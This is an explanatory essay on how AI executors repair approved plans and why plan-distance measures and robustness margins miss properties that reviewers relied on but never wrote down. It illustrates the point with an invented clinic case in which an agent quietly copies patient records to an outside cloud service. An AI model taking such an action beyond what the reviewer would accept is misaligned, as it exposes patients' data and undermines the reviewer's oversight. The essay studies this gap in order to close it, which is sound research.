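# Unwritten properties of approved plans, and why robustness margins do not cover them

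## Approving a plan and then changing it

People often treat planning, approving and carrying out work as separate steps. For example, an engineer draws up a plan, a manager approves it and a crew does the job. Work done by AI systems can be divided the same way. One system proposes a sequence of actions, which we call the plan. The reviewer, a person or committee, examines and approves the plan before anything happens. The executor, which may be the same system or another one, then carries it out.

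Reviewers usually have a specification to check a plan against. It lists written properties, such as a deadline or a spending limit, many of which software can test automatically. Reviewers also rely on things nobody wrote down. They know the setting, they notice that a plan leaves certain things alone, and they might reject a plan that met every written condition but did something unwelcome along the way. A tacit approved property is one that the approval depended on but the specification did not include.

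Unwritten properties become a problem when a plan changes after approval. For some written properties, researchers can calculate a margin, which is how far events can drift from the plan's predictions before the property fails. No comparable figure exists for unwritten properties. An executor that changes an approved plan can check that the new version still meets the deadline, but it has no similar way to check that the reviewer would still approve it.

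### Separate roles for planning, choosing and acting

Eric Drexler's proposal for AI safety, "open agencies", builds on this separation of roles. He offers it as an alternative to the single agent pictured in much earlier thinking about AI risk, which holds its own goals, forms plans internally and acts on them, possibly against human opposition. In an open agency, people prompt generative models with goals, and the models return many different plans, most of which nobody uses. Separate evaluators compare the plans and help people choose. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitoring guides any revisions.

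The open agency model describes roles without specifying which systems fill them, so one large AI model could in principle fill them all. The safety benefit comes partly from the planner having to spell out its plan so that other components can act on it, whereas a single agent's plan may stay hidden inside it. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. The arrangement suits large jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, but Drexler notes that people already use AI this way for smaller jobs such as travel, where a system suggests options and then makes the bookings.

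Much of this benefit depends on the executor running the plan that people chose. Drexler expects plans to change along the way, but does not say how much an executor may change them before people have to decide again.

### Why executors change plans

In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) say that plans stop working because the world differs from what the planner expected or because the goals change. The first problem usually shows up as a failed precondition, a condition that must hold before an action can start. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), outside events or the actions of other agents can cause such failures. A planner cannot prepare for every contingency in advance when nobody has a model of the uncertainty or when the possible surprises are unlimited, as Saetti and Scala (2025) observe in *Optimally stable plan repair*.

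An executor with a broken plan can stop and ask, which is the safest response when someone is available to answer and the work can wait. Otherwise it can discard the plan and make a new one from the current situation (replanning), or change the parts that no longer work (repair).

The way an approved plan is fixed makes a large difference to how much of it survives. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of fixing travel itineraries when a flight, hotel or attraction is cancelled after the traveller has accepted the plan. In the 500 cases with a single disruption, the best full replanner succeeded 97.0 percent of the time and a repair method called IPyHOPPER 96.8 percent, a difference of one case. But the replanner's successful fixes changed about 6.6 items and kept 65 percent of the original itinerary, while IPyHOPPER's changed one item and kept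 about 93 percent. When several things went wrong at once, full replanning had the highest success rate.

A repair counted as successful in this study if the new itinerary avoided the cancelled items and passed checks on requirements, preferences, budget, timing and location. Those are all written properties. The results show that repair can restore them while leaving most of a plan unchanged, but not whether travellers would have accepted the new itineraries.

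### Measuring how far a plan has moved

To compare repairs, researchers need a measure of how much a plan has changed. The most common one comes from Fox and colleagues. It counts the actions that appear only in the old plan and adds the actions that appear only in the new one. If π is the old plan and π′ the new one, the plan distance D is

D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

where π \ π′ means "the actions in π that are not in π′" and the vertical bars mean "the number of". Repeats count, at least in the version that Saetti and Scala use: if the old plan contains an action three times and the new plan once, that adds two. The order of the actions makes no difference. Swapping one action for another adds two, because one action has gone and another has arrived.

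Saetti and Scala illustrate the measure with an agent that moves around a grid to fetch a key. Positions are given as (column, row). The agent starts at (4,0) and the key is at (0,3). The original plan has seven moves: one left to (3,0), two up, three left and one up. After the first move, the agent finds a wall that was unknown when the plan was made. It can continue left along the bottom row and then go up column 0, which shares only the last move with the old plan. Or it can step back to (4,0), go around the wall and rejoin the old route at (3,2).

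| Repair | Moves still to make | Old actions dropped | New actions added | Plan distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue along the bottom row | 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Step back and rejoin the old route | 8 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The second repair is the closest one possible, and it is also the longer walk. Plan distance is therefore separate from efficiency, and an executor that minimises it will sometimes accept a worse plan in order to stay near the old one. (Both totals count the first step as dropped, although the agent has already taken it. Leaving it out would lower each figure by one and keep the ranking.)

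The measure is easy to compute but crude. In *Plan proximity*, Patrón and Birch (2009) objected that it ignores the order of actions and the state in which a plan leaves the world. A plan that does A and then B has distance zero from one that does B and then A, even if the order decides the outcome. They proposed a replacement that accounts for both order and final state.

*Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) shows a different gap. A repair that is closer to the original plan can be worse for someone who was relying on that plan. In one hand-built example, a delivery agent has told a second agent that a certain van will be in a certain city at a certain time, and then the delivery agent's plan fails. The delivery agent can use a truck instead, at plan distance 10, or send a driver to fetch the van, at distance 14. If it uses the truck, the van is left in the wrong place and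 the second agent loses 368 units of time. If the driver fetches the van, the second agent loses no time.

### The case for staying close

Despite these flaws, researchers have given several reasons for preferring repairs with a small plan distance, some of which directly concern approval. Saetti and Scala write that stability matters when people have already put considerable effort into validating a plan. They argue that a similar plan keeps behaviour coherent and reduces the mental load on the people watching. They extend the idea to a library of expert-validated plans, where the best repair is the one closest to any plan in the library.

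Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, describe the benefit of keeping a new plan close to the old one as less checking, since every difference between the two takes effort to compare. They give three reasons why someone might have to compare them: other agents may have built their own plans on the old one, human supervisors may need an explanation, and the planner's model of the world may have been incomplete, so that a changed plan needs extra simulation or analysis to make up for what the model lacks. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, add that radical changes in response to trivial upsets confuse users.

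Much of this rests on a broader claim that staying close to a plan people have validated preserves the value of their validation. This could mean that a small change takes less work to review again than a large one, which is plausible but assumes that someone does review the change. It could also mean, more strongly, that a small change needs little or no new review because most of the original approval carries over. An executor that repairs a plan while its reviewer is asleep depends on this stronger claim.

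The evidence for the stronger reading is thin. Talamadupula and colleagues define their saving by whether the new plan can be executed, which reveals little about whether a supervisor would want it. They also found that plan distance is a poor proxy for other goals of replanning, such as keeping commitments to other agents. Babli and colleagues argue from users' trust and from disruption to other agents, but they tested only the second argument. Saetti and Scala limit the measure to settings where the presence or absence of an action is a good indicator of how an agent behaves.

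### Putting a price on change

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, November 2026) gives the most explicit recent version of the argument. It penalizes plan distance because other people and systems rely on the existing plan. Tewari's first example is that human overseers may have approved it. Tewari calls the penalty for each unit of distance, σ, the stability price. An agent weighs this penalty together with the quality of the new plan and the resources needed to produce it.

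Suppose that replanning would be the better choice if nobody minded the change. Repair still wins if σ is at least

σ* = (Δ + c_R − c_P) / (n (δ_P − δ_R))

Here Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new plan, c_R and c_P are the costs of repairing and replanning, n is the number of actions remaining, and δ_R and δ_P are the plan distances per remaining action for repairing and replanning. The numerator is the net loss from repairing, and the denominator is the plan distance that repairing avoids. Tewari's baseline settings describe a plan of 30 actions worth 40 units. If a failure affects half the actions, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.12 units per unit of plan distance.

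That threshold rises to about 0.27 if replanning takes no effort. This case matters because language models are making new plans easy to produce. Without a stability price, Tewari's agent would then make a new plan whenever something goes wrong, provided the goal is still worth pursuing. Only the stability price keeps it committed to the plan that people approved. Tewari concludes that designers should set this price deliberately and apply it to the distance each revision adds.

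The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments on deployed agents. It assumes a loss to the reviewer when an action changes, without deriving that loss from an account of reviewing. Tewari describes the assumption that the loss grows in proportion to distance as an approximation, and discloses an affiliation with an investment firm focused on AI.

That assumption matters, as one of Tewari's own remarks shows. Suppose that any change sends the plan back for a full review that takes the same effort each time. Repairing and replanning both trigger the review, so it gives no reason to prefer the closer plan. Plan distance matters to the choice only if each additional changed action further damages the approval. If one particular action can undo the approval by itself, you can't detect that by counting changed actions.

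### A clinic moves its records

A small invented case makes the difficulty concrete. A clinic wants to move its patient records to a new server overnight. An AI agent proposes this plan:

1. Stop changes to the old database.
2. Write a temporary copy of the records to the local disk.
3. Load the temporary copy onto the new server.
4. Check that every record has arrived.
5. Connect the clinic's software to the new server.

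The specification requires the move to finish by 06:00 with every record intact. The agent predicts that the move will finish at 04:30. The reviewer reads the plan, approves it and goes home.

During step 2, the local disk fills up. The agent has permission to repair the plan, so it replaces only that action and writes the temporary copy to a cloud storage account run by an outside company. Step 3 stays the same because it refers to the temporary copy but doesn't specify its location. The repair removes one action and adds another, so the plan distance is 2. The transfer is slower, and the new plan finishes at 05:00, an hour before the deadline. Every record arrives and every written check passes.

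But patient data has left the clinic, and the reviewer would have refused a plan that sent it out. Nobody had written a rule against this because the approved plan kept the records on the clinic's own machines, so the question never came up.

The agent could instead have moved the records in two halves and cleared the disk in between. That would have replaced two actions (the single write and the single load) with five, for a plan distance of 7. Suppose this repair would have finished after 05:00 but still before 06:00. The data would have stayed in the building, and the reviewer would have had no reason to object. An executor that minimizes plan distance would still choose the cloud, and a penalty for each changed action would strengthen that preference.

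## What a robustness margin is and what it requires

The clinic's original plan and the cloud repair both met the deadline, so a yes-or-no check gives them the same result, even though the repaired plan finishes half an hour closer to the deadline. A robustness margin measures that difference. The definition used here comes from *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009). Fainekos and Pappas wanted a better way to test physical systems such as electronic circuits. They start with two signals that satisfy the same rule: if the value falls below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. One signal only just satisfies the rule, and a little noise makes it fail.

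### Distance to the nearest failure

The definition starts with a state space, the set of all states the model can represent, and a metric d that gives the distance between any two of them. Under any metric, the distance is zero only between a state and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third state never makes it shorter.

The next step is to measure the distance between whole behaviours. Fainekos and Pappas use the largest gap between them at any one moment:

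ρ(s, s′) = the largest value of d(s(t), s′(t)) over all times t

A robot that strays 5 metres from its path for one second is at distance 5 from its planned behaviour, while one that runs 1 metre off course all day is at distance 1.

Finally, a robustness margin requires a property. Fainekos and Pappas write properties in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on what happens and when. Each formula divides the possible behaviours into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. The margin of a behaviour, which they call the robustness degree, is its distance from the other group, positive if the behaviour satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it.

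The main guarantee follows from the definition. If a behaviour has a nonzero margin ε, every behaviour less than |ε| away has the same truth value. (Otherwise, the group with the opposite truth value would be closer than |ε|, which contradicts the definition.) So if a system's predicted behaviour has a margin of 3, and an engineer can show that disturbances never push the system more than 2 units from that behaviour, the property will hold in every disturbed run.

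Fainekos and Pappas illustrate this with paths that have two time steps and a single number at each step. The property requires the number to stay between 1 and 2 until it is in a lower range, from 0 up to but not including 1. A path can satisfy this by starting in the lower range, or by starting between 1 and 2 and being in the lower range at the second step.

The first path goes from 1 to 0.5, so it satisfies the property. Its starting value has plenty of room to change, because a small drop puts it in the lower range immediately and a small rise keeps it between 1 and 2. The second value limits the margin to 0.5, because a rise of that size takes it out of the lower range.

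The second path goes from 1.7 to 1.3 and violates the property. Lowering the first value by just over 0.7 or the second by just over 0.3 would fix it. The smaller change determines the margin, which is −0.3. Any path closer than 0.3 to this one also fails.

### Estimating the margin from the formula

Finding a margin directly means searching all possible behaviours for the nearest one with the opposite truth value, which is rarely practical. Quantitative semantics avoids this search by using a set of rules to calculate a number from the formula and a single behaviour, where ordinary logic would give only true or false.

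| Part of the formula | Its value |
|---|---|
| A basic condition | Distance from the current state to the edge of the region where the condition holds, negative if the state is outside |
| not A | The value of A with its sign changed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| always A | The smallest value of A over the period |
| eventually A | The largest value of A over the period |

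"And" takes the minimum because both parts must hold, so the weaker one fails first. "Or" takes the maximum because the stronger part is enough. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must always stay within range of a wifi router. At each moment, the value is the router's range minus the robot's distance from it. The value for the whole trip is the smallest of these, reached when the robot is farthest away.

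The result is a lower bound on the size of the margin, and can be loose. For the two-step paths, the property amounts to "the first value is in the lower range, or the first value is between 1 and 2 and the second is in the lower range". The path from 1.7 to 1.3 gets max(−0.7, min(0.3, −0.3)) = −0.3, which is exact. But the path from 1 to 0.5 gets max(0, min(0, 0.5)) = 0, although its margin is 0.5. Its first value is on the border between the two ranges, so it scores zero for each of them separately, even though the path would still satisfy the property if that value moved slightly in either direction.

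Fainekos and Pappas give further examples of the same problem. Suppose a signal stays at 0 and must at every moment lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover −2 to 2, so the margin is 2, but the rules give 1. If the signal must instead always be either at least 0 or at most 0, the margin is infinite because every number meets the requirement, but the rules give 0.

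These errors never make a behaviour look safer than it is. The property holds if the estimate is positive and fails if it is negative. The estimate is also exact for a satisfied property built only from basic conditions, "and" and "always", such as "always stay a metre from people and always stay below the speed limit".

### Applying a margin to a second system

Engineers often test a simulation and then build the real thing, which never behaves in quite the same way. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, work out when a result for one system also applies to a similar one. Let C(y) be a score for how well a behaviour y meets a requirement, such as the estimate above. The score must satisfy the Hölder condition, which limits how fast it can change as behaviours move apart:

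|C(y1) − C(y2)| ≤ H · d(y1, y2)^γ

Here d is the distance between two whole behaviours, and H and γ are positive constants. If γ is 1, the score changes by at most H for each unit of distance. If γ is 1/2, small distances allow larger changes. For example, a distance of 0.01 allows a change of up to 0.1H, rather than 0.01H.

Now suppose the first system scores at least c and the second system's behaviour stays within ε of it. The second system then scores at least c − Hε^γ. Imagine that the clinic had rehearsed its move on a test server:

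| What someone must know | In the rehearsal |
|---|---|
| The score C | Minutes to spare before 06:00 |
| The metric d | Minutes between the two finishing times |
| The constants H and γ | Both 1, since a minute's delay costs a minute |
| The first system's score c | 90 minutes |
| The largest distance ε between the systems | 40 minutes |

The real move would have at least 90 − 40 = 50 minutes to spare. Without a figure for ε, the rehearsal would guarantee nothing about the real move.

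When the systems behave randomly, the chances of failure add up. If the first system reaches its score in at least 95 percent of runs, and the two systems stay within ε in at least 95 percent, then the second reaches the reduced score in at least 90 percent. Qin and colleagues estimate ε from paired runs of the two systems. In a simulated car example with 3,000 pairs, the 95 percent bound was about 0.71 when they measured the largest gap at any moment, and about 2.72 when they used a metric that accumulates squared gaps over the whole run. Both bounds are for the same cars, so a distance or a margin means little unless the metric is stated.

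They also considered comparing systems by how often each satisfies a requirement, but rejected this as a definition of similarity because two systems can succeed about equally often while behaving in completely different ways.

Qin and colleagues give H = γ = 1 for the quantitative semantics of temporal logic when distance means the largest gap at any moment, which fits basic conditions scored as plain distances. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) gives a more general version in which the constant depends on the functions used to score the basic conditions. It requires that those functions have bounded slopes and that every time interval in the formula be finite and include its endpoints. The operations in the table never magnify a difference, so any magnification comes from the basic conditions. For instance, rewriting the wifi rule in centimetres while still measuring the robot's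 movements in metres makes every score 100 times larger and raises H to 100, without making the robot any safer.

### Margins in time

A deadline needs a different measure from the one Fainekos and Pappas used. They measure how far a behaviour's values can move while its timing stays fixed, so their margin would not cover a run with the right values at the wrong times. Other researchers measure time robustness, which *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes as the largest shift into the past or future that does not violate the condition.

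For the clinic, each behaviour can be described by its finishing time alone, with distance measured in minutes. The boundary between success and failure is 06:00. The original plan had a predicted finish of 04:30, so its deadline margin was 90 minutes. The cloud repair had a predicted finish of 05:00, so its margin was 60 minutes. Splitting the records in half would have left less than 60 minutes, so the cloud repair is better by deadline margin, as it is by plan distance.

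*Towards Efficient Anytime Computation and Execution of Decoupled Robustness Envelopes* (Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues, 2019) presents a more detailed version of this idea from planning research. It calculates ranges for quantities such as how long each action takes or how fast a battery drains. The plan remains valid as long as every quantity stays in its range. The executor compares its observations with these ranges and makes a new plan only when an observation falls outside them. In tests on logistics problems, this led to fewer new plans and more successful runs than using an executor that simply carried on with the plan.

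The clinic's five steps run one after another, so they share its 90 spare minutes. Each step could be allowed 18 extra minutes, or the loading step could be allowed all 90. Neither set of ranges contains the other, so there is no single best one. Whoever sets the ranges has to decide which delays matter most.

Separate margins for space and time can also be misleading when both kinds of error happen together. Suppose a cart travels at 1 metre per second and must be within 5 metres of a mark at noon. Its plan puts it on the mark then. It can tolerate either a position error of 5 metres alone or a delay of 5 seconds alone. But if it is 3 metres behind its planned position and 3 seconds late, it will be 6 metres from the mark and will fail.

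*Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) addresses this by replacing the two numbers with a set of pairs. Each pair gives a position error and a time shift that the behaviour can withstand together, and neither can increase unless the other decreases. For the cart, these are the pairs that add up to 5, such as 2 metres and 3 seconds. The time shift can also differ between parts of the system, as when one sensor lags behind another.

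Schön and Lindemann's method shows which requirement is closest to failing, and this can change as delays grow. In a simulated flight, a fighter jet had to avoid a no-fly zone, leave a threatened corridor in time and climb to a set altitude within a certain period. The climb was closest to failing for time shifts of less than 30 steps, and the corridor exit was closest from 30 steps on. A margin for position errors alone would have identified only the climb. To keep the calculation manageable, they extend the minimum and maximum rules to sets of pairs, so their results are again cautious estimates.

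### Small edits can cause large changes in behaviour

All of these margins measure distances between behaviours, whereas plan distance counts actions, so a repair with a small plan distance can fall far outside a margin. Suppose a warehouse robot's plan is to turn left at a junction and then move forward ten times, one metre each time. A repair replaces the left turn with a right turn. The plan distance is only 2, but the robot ends up 20 metres from where it would have been. If the plan had 100 forward moves, the same edit would put the robot 200 metres away, and the plan distance would still be 2.

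So plan distance can't simply replace d in the transfer condition. Someone would first have to show how much each edit can change the behaviour, and for the robot that depends on everything after the turn.

Two plans can also differ more in their actions than in the states they pass through. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) compares plans by their actions, their states and their causal links, which record how one action makes another possible. Two plans in its worked example have no actions in common, so their action distance is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their state distance is lower, but its value depends on how the longer plan's extra states are treated. It is 13/18 if each extra state counts as a complete mismatch, and 1/2 if the shorter plan's agent is assumed to wait at the goal.

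Nguyen and colleagues note that comparing plans by their actions requires no knowledge of the problem, while comparing them by their states requires a simulator to work out what each plan would do. Plan distance takes little computation because it skips the simulation. An executor that relies on a margin has to predict the repaired plan's behaviour and check how far that behaviour has moved.

### What every margin needs

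A robustness margin first requires a property defined clearly enough to tell which behaviours satisfy it and which violate it. Otherwise there is no boundary to measure from. "Finish at a reasonable hour" does not meet this requirement until someone specifies the hour, as in "finish by 06:00".

The property also has to depend on modelled variables. A behaviour is a sequence of states in the model, so two runs that differ only in something the model leaves out count as the same behaviour, and the distance between them is zero. If the clinic's model tracks times and record counts but not room temperature, it can't yield a margin for keeping the server room cool.

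The third requirement is a metric, which is useful only if it distinguishes small departures from large ones. Setting the distance to 0 for identical behaviours and 1 for all others gives a valid metric, but every satisfied property that could fail then has a margin of 1, which covers only behaviours identical to the original. A single margin for several requirements also needs a common scale for different kinds of departure. For example, the clinic's specification covers both the deadline and the records, and taking the smaller of "90 minutes" and "one lost record" makes no sense until someone decides how many minutes are equivalent to one lost record.

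A plan can lack a usable margin in different ways, which need different remedies. If the margin is actually zero, the behaviour is right at the boundary, and an arbitrarily small change could alter the truth value. For example, a clinic plan with a predicted finish of exactly 06:00 would have a deadline margin of zero, and it would be sensible to look for a plan with more slack. An estimate of zero is weaker evidence that the behaviour is at the boundary, as the path from 1 to 0.5 showed. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a computed value of zero as inconclusive.

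Sometimes the margin exists but nobody has computed it. The clinic's original plan had 90 minutes to spare whether or not anyone calculated it. For complicated properties, the calculation may require too much computation, and Schön and Lindemann describe exact margins as intractable to compute for most temporal-logic formulas. More computing power or a cautious estimate can help.

An undefined margin is different because at least one of the requirements is missing, and computation cannot supply it. "Patient data stays in the clinic" had no margin when the reviewer approved the plan because it was not in the specification. Even if someone wrote the rule and added the location of every copy to the model, they would still have to decide whether a copy in the building next door is a smaller departure than one on another continent.

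## What counts as a tacit approved property

The clinic's approved plan had many features that its specification left out. It kept patient data in the building, put the temporary copy in a single file, and had five steps. The reviewer cared about the first and probably not the others. A definition has to separate them, because an executor that treated every unwritten feature as protected could never change anything.

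A property P is a tacit approved property of a plan if it meets three conditions:

- The plan has P.
- The specification neither contains P nor implies it.
- The reviewer approved the plan, but would have refused any otherwise acceptable version that they knew to lack P.

The second condition mentions implication because a specification covers more than its literal wording. For example, nobody wrote "finish before noon" for the clinic, but the 06:00 deadline guarantees it. The third condition defines what it means for an approval to have "depended on" something, and it causes most of the difficulties.

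### Approval as a finding and as permission

Approving a plan can mean making a finding, which is a judgement that the plan has certain qualities, for example that it is safe for the records and considerate towards patients. It can also mean giving permission, which authorises someone to carry the plan out. One signature usually expresses both, but a manager can give one without the other. A manager may think a plan is excellent and still refuse permission because the budget is frozen, or may sign a plan without reading it.

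Permission applies only to the plan that the reviewer saw, so it doesn't carry over if the agent replaces step 2. A finding can carry over, because it concerns a quality that other plans may share. If the reviewer approved the plan after finding that the data would stay in the clinic, that finding also supports the repair that moves the records in two halves, but not the cloud repair. Someone still has to check which repairs have the quality.

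Reviewers can give wider permission in advance, as the clinic's reviewer did by allowing repairs. But sensible permission has limits, and unless the reviewer lists every allowed change, those limits must describe qualities the plan has to keep. The clinic's agent had no such description, so its permission, taken literally, covered the cloud repair.

A property can count as tacitly approved even if the reviewer never thought about it. Suppose a reviewer approves a plan in which data happens to stay in the building, without considering whether it might leave. They have not decided that data must stay there, but they would have refused a plan that they knew would send data out. That is enough under the definition, so the word "approved" is a little loose. An executor that relies on such a property is predicting what the reviewer would say, and it should not report the prediction as the reviewer's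 decision.

One reason to accept the generous usage is that approval normally works this way. Reviewers don't record that a plan avoids setting fire to the building, but it would be odd to conclude that they left the matter open. The drawback is that the list of tacit approved properties is endless, so nobody can write it all down in advance, although anyone can propose a candidate and test it.

### Applying the counterfactual test

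The test asks whether the reviewer would have withheld approval if they had known that a feature was missing. For the clinic, it might give these results:

| Feature of the approved plan | A version without it | Reviewer's decision | Status of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes by 06:00 | Finishes at 06:30 | Refuse | Written property |
| Keeps patient data in the clinic | Copies the data to an outside company | Refuse | Tacit approved property |
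| Makes one temporary file | Makes two temporary files | Approve | Incidental |

One refusal isn't enough to identify the property, because a plan can lack it in different ways. Another clinic's reviewer might refuse to send out a readable copy of the data but accept an encrypted one. For that reviewer, "data stays in the clinic" is too strict, and the approval depended on something closer to "no outsider can read the data". Finding the right wording means considering several versions of the plan and loosening the property until the reviewer would refuse every version that lacks it. The circumstances also have to stay as they were on the night of the approval, since a reviewer who would normally refuse the cloud might accept it if the old server were about to fail.

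The test becomes less clear when reviewers disagree. Suppose three people approve plans by majority vote. One objects only to sending data outside, another only to messaging patients overnight, and the third only to deleting the old records early. A repair that does one of these things gets two votes and passes, so none of the three properties qualifies by itself. A repair that does two of them gets one vote and fails. The committee's approval therefore depended on the plan doing at most one of the three. An executor that tests each property separately would miss this. If approval had to be unanimous, all three properties would qualify.

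The definition here is based on what the actual reviewer would have refused, so it identifies what the approval depended on without implying that all of it deserves protection. Using a reasonable reviewer instead would avoid these complications and exclude bad reasons, such as approving the plan because it used a server from a relative's company. But that would identify what the approval should have depended on, which is a different question.

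Hindsight can distort the answers. If the cloud company leaks the records a week later, everyone involved will say they would have refused, though the same reviewer might have praised the agent's resourcefulness had nothing gone wrong. The test concerns what a reviewer would decide knowing the plan but not the outcome, so it is best to ask before anyone carries out the repair. After that, a comparable reviewer who hasn't heard what happened may give a more reliable answer than the original one.

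Even a well-timed question can lead someone to form a new answer instead of revealing one they already had. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) describes 34 simulated interviews in which a software analyst questioned people about systems they wanted. In one, a physician proposed a tool to help general practitioners diagnose skin conditions, and agreed that its goal was to reduce unnecessary visits to dermatologists. Later the physician mentioned patients who had received the wrong medicine, which didn't fit that goal. When the analyst pointed this out, the physician hesitated for ten seconds, then said the main objective was to help doctors recognise conditions that could be severe.

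Ferrari and colleagues classify this as a goal that neither person had known about. The physician may have held it all along or formed it during those ten seconds, and the interview doesn't show which. Similarly, when a reviewer is asked about a side effect they hadn't considered, their answer is useful guidance for the next decision but weaker evidence of what the previous decision depended on.

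A property can count even if the plan has it by accident, because the test concerns only the reviewer's reasons for refusing. The clinic's agent, for example, may have chosen the local disk for its speed, with no thought of privacy. The case is harder when the reviewer relies on a property without knowing it. Every successful move in the past may have used a certain type of disk, without anyone knowing that the type matters. Collins (2001), who studied how scientists pass on experimental skills, calls this unrecognized knowledge and notes that advances in science can make it explicit.

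A reviewer who knew only that a plan used another type of disk would not have refused it, but one who also knew the consequences would have. So "had the reviewer known" has to specify how much the reviewer knows. If it covers only the missing feature, dangerous changes will look acceptable. If it covers every consequence, the test depends on hindsight and on a perfect judge whom nobody can consult. A workable compromise is to include the consequences that a competent person could have worked out at the time.

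### Why reviewers leave properties unwritten

The philosopher Michael Polanyi's classic account of tacit knowledge, *The Tacit Dimension*, begins from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". In a paper on the structure of tacit knowing, Polanyi explains this with two kinds of awareness. People can describe what they focus on, but they are often unsure, or quite ignorant, of the clues they rely on while focusing on something else. Similarly, a reviewer asking whether a plan looks safe may attend to the plan as a whole and use details they could not list.

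Polanyi also argues, in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, that people see parts differently within a whole than in isolation. If a reviewer judged the clinic's plan as a whole, there may be no separate finding about step 2 to carry over to its replacement.

People could easily state much of what they leave unsaid. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge by what stops people from stating it. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical ability that people can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language. Somatic knowledge has little to do with approving a written plan, but the difference between the other two kinds matters a great deal, because a reviewer can supply relational knowledge if asked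 the right question.

Research on software requirements has many examples of the relational kind. In the interviews by Ferrari and colleagues, an art historian wanted a system to match paintings with their painters. The historian knew that many of the relevant photograph archives existed only on paper but didn't think this mattered. The analyst found out by asking which digital format the pictures were in.

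In *Unknown knowns*, Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh (2011) give four reasons why a customer's knowledge may not reach an analyst. The customer may withhold it for personal advantage, not realise its value, try and fail to articulate it, or not know that they have it. A direct question would have been enough for the art historian. It helps less when people can't find the words, and someone who is hiding a reason may not answer honestly.

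Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013) point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that people can communicate without tediously spelling everything out, provided they share an understanding of what they leave unsaid. A colleague who has worked at the clinic for years probably knows not to send patient records to an outside company. A reviewer who gives an AI agent the same brief instructions they would give that colleague assumes that the agent shares the colleague's understanding.

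The definition of a tacit approved property is broader than these accounts of tacit knowledge, because a reviewer's approval can depend on facts the reviewer doesn't know. In the framework that Ferrari and colleagues adapt from Gervasi's group, tacit knowledge is relevant information that the customer has but doesn't express well enough for the analyst to use. In one of their interviews, about a smart lift, neither the customer nor the analyst thought about safety certification. Ferrari and colleagues class this as an unknown unknown rather than tacit knowledge. Yet if the customer would have refused a design that could never be certified, certifiability was a tacit approved property of any design they accepted.

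Collective knowledge raises the question of whose judgment an approval expresses. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins places this knowledge in society itself, with individuals drawing on it as parasites. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, which doesn't establish any collective facts. Turner's view makes it more plausible that someone could recover an unwritten standard by asking enough individuals. On Collins's view, even a complete record of one reviewer's opinions could go out of date as society changed. On either view, a single reviewer is an incomplete source for a standard that many people share.

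### Three kinds of unwritten property

Tacit approved properties fall into three kinds, depending on whether a reviewer can state the property and whether the model used to check the plan can represent it. Each kind needs different work before it could have a usable margin.

**Expressible in modelled variables.** The approved plan copies the records and leaves the originals in place. The reviewer expects them to stay until staff have checked the copy in the morning. Suppose the old database is on the disk that fills up, and the agent makes room by deleting each batch of old records once its copy reaches the new server. The move still finishes on time and every record arrives, but staff have no originals to restore from if they find errors.

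If the model tracks the number of records in each database and the time of the staff check, no new variables are needed to express the unwritten rule that the old database must keep every record until the check is complete. Once written down, the rule can have a margin. For example, if the check is due to end at 09:00 and the old records are due for deletion at 10:00, the check can run up to an hour late.

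A tacit approved property may depend on a variable the model lacks. The reviewer could easily have said "keep patient data in the building", but the clinic's model has no variable for the location of the temporary copy, so nobody can write the rule formally until someone adds one.

Whether a property is of this kind depends on the model as well as on the property. A hospital whose planning software already records where every file is stored could treat the same rule as merely unwritten. Asking reviewers better questions is only a partial remedy, because a reviewer may give a clear answer that the model can't represent.

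**A judgment with no agreed defining condition.** Suppose a repair takes the clinic's online booking page down for a few hours, and the agent adds a 3 a.m. text message to tell patients. The model can easily include the time of the message, and the reviewer can easily say that this one is unacceptable. But nobody has a condition that separates acceptable messages from unacceptable ones.

A ban on messages between 22:00 and 07:00 would settle this case, but it would also block a warning that a patient has received a dangerous prescription. If the rule added "unless it is urgent", reviewers would have to judge what counts as urgent. They may agree about both messages and still disagree about a reminder for a 7 a.m. appointment that requires fasting. More variables, such as the content of the message and the patient's condition, would give them better information, but they would still have to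 decide which messages to allow. The clinic could adopt a fixed rule, but that rule would replace the judgment that the approval depended on and would sometimes give a different answer.

A property can move into or out of these kinds over time. A new rule or a better model can move a property out of the first two, and reviewers who work together long enough may come to agree on a condition for something that used to need judgment. Conversely, a clinic that replaces its planning software with a simpler version may lose a variable that an old rule relied on.

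### A boundary case: the Hyatt Regency walkways

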